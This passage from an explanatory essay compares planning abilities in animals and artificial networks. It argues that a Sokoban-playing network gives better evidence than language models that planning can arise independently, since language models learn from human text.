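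Closely related species don't always do equally well on planning tests. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that squirrel monkeys seemed to plan for a need they didn't currently feel, while rhesus macaques failed. Scrub-jays and Canada jays also differed in the breakfast test. These differences could reflect what each species needs in its habitat, or just how well the test suits it. Researchers also tend to choose species such as crows and *Portia* because they already seem clever, so these species' successes don't show how common planning is.

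Artificial networks don't share our ancestry, but people design them and choose what they learn. The Sokoban network is good evidence of a separate origin because it developed its method by trial and error, without examples of human play, but its designers did help by giving it a memory with the same layout as the board.

Language models provide much less independent evidence because they learn from text in which people describe the world, explain their plans and use existing languages. A model that breaks a journey into stages may be reusing a human plan, and its grammar comes from languages that people developed. Its abilities can still be real, just as a child's are after learning from adults, but they aren't further evidence that planning or grammar arises independently. That evidence would have to come from agents that develop these abilities without human text, as the Sokoban network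 did with planning.
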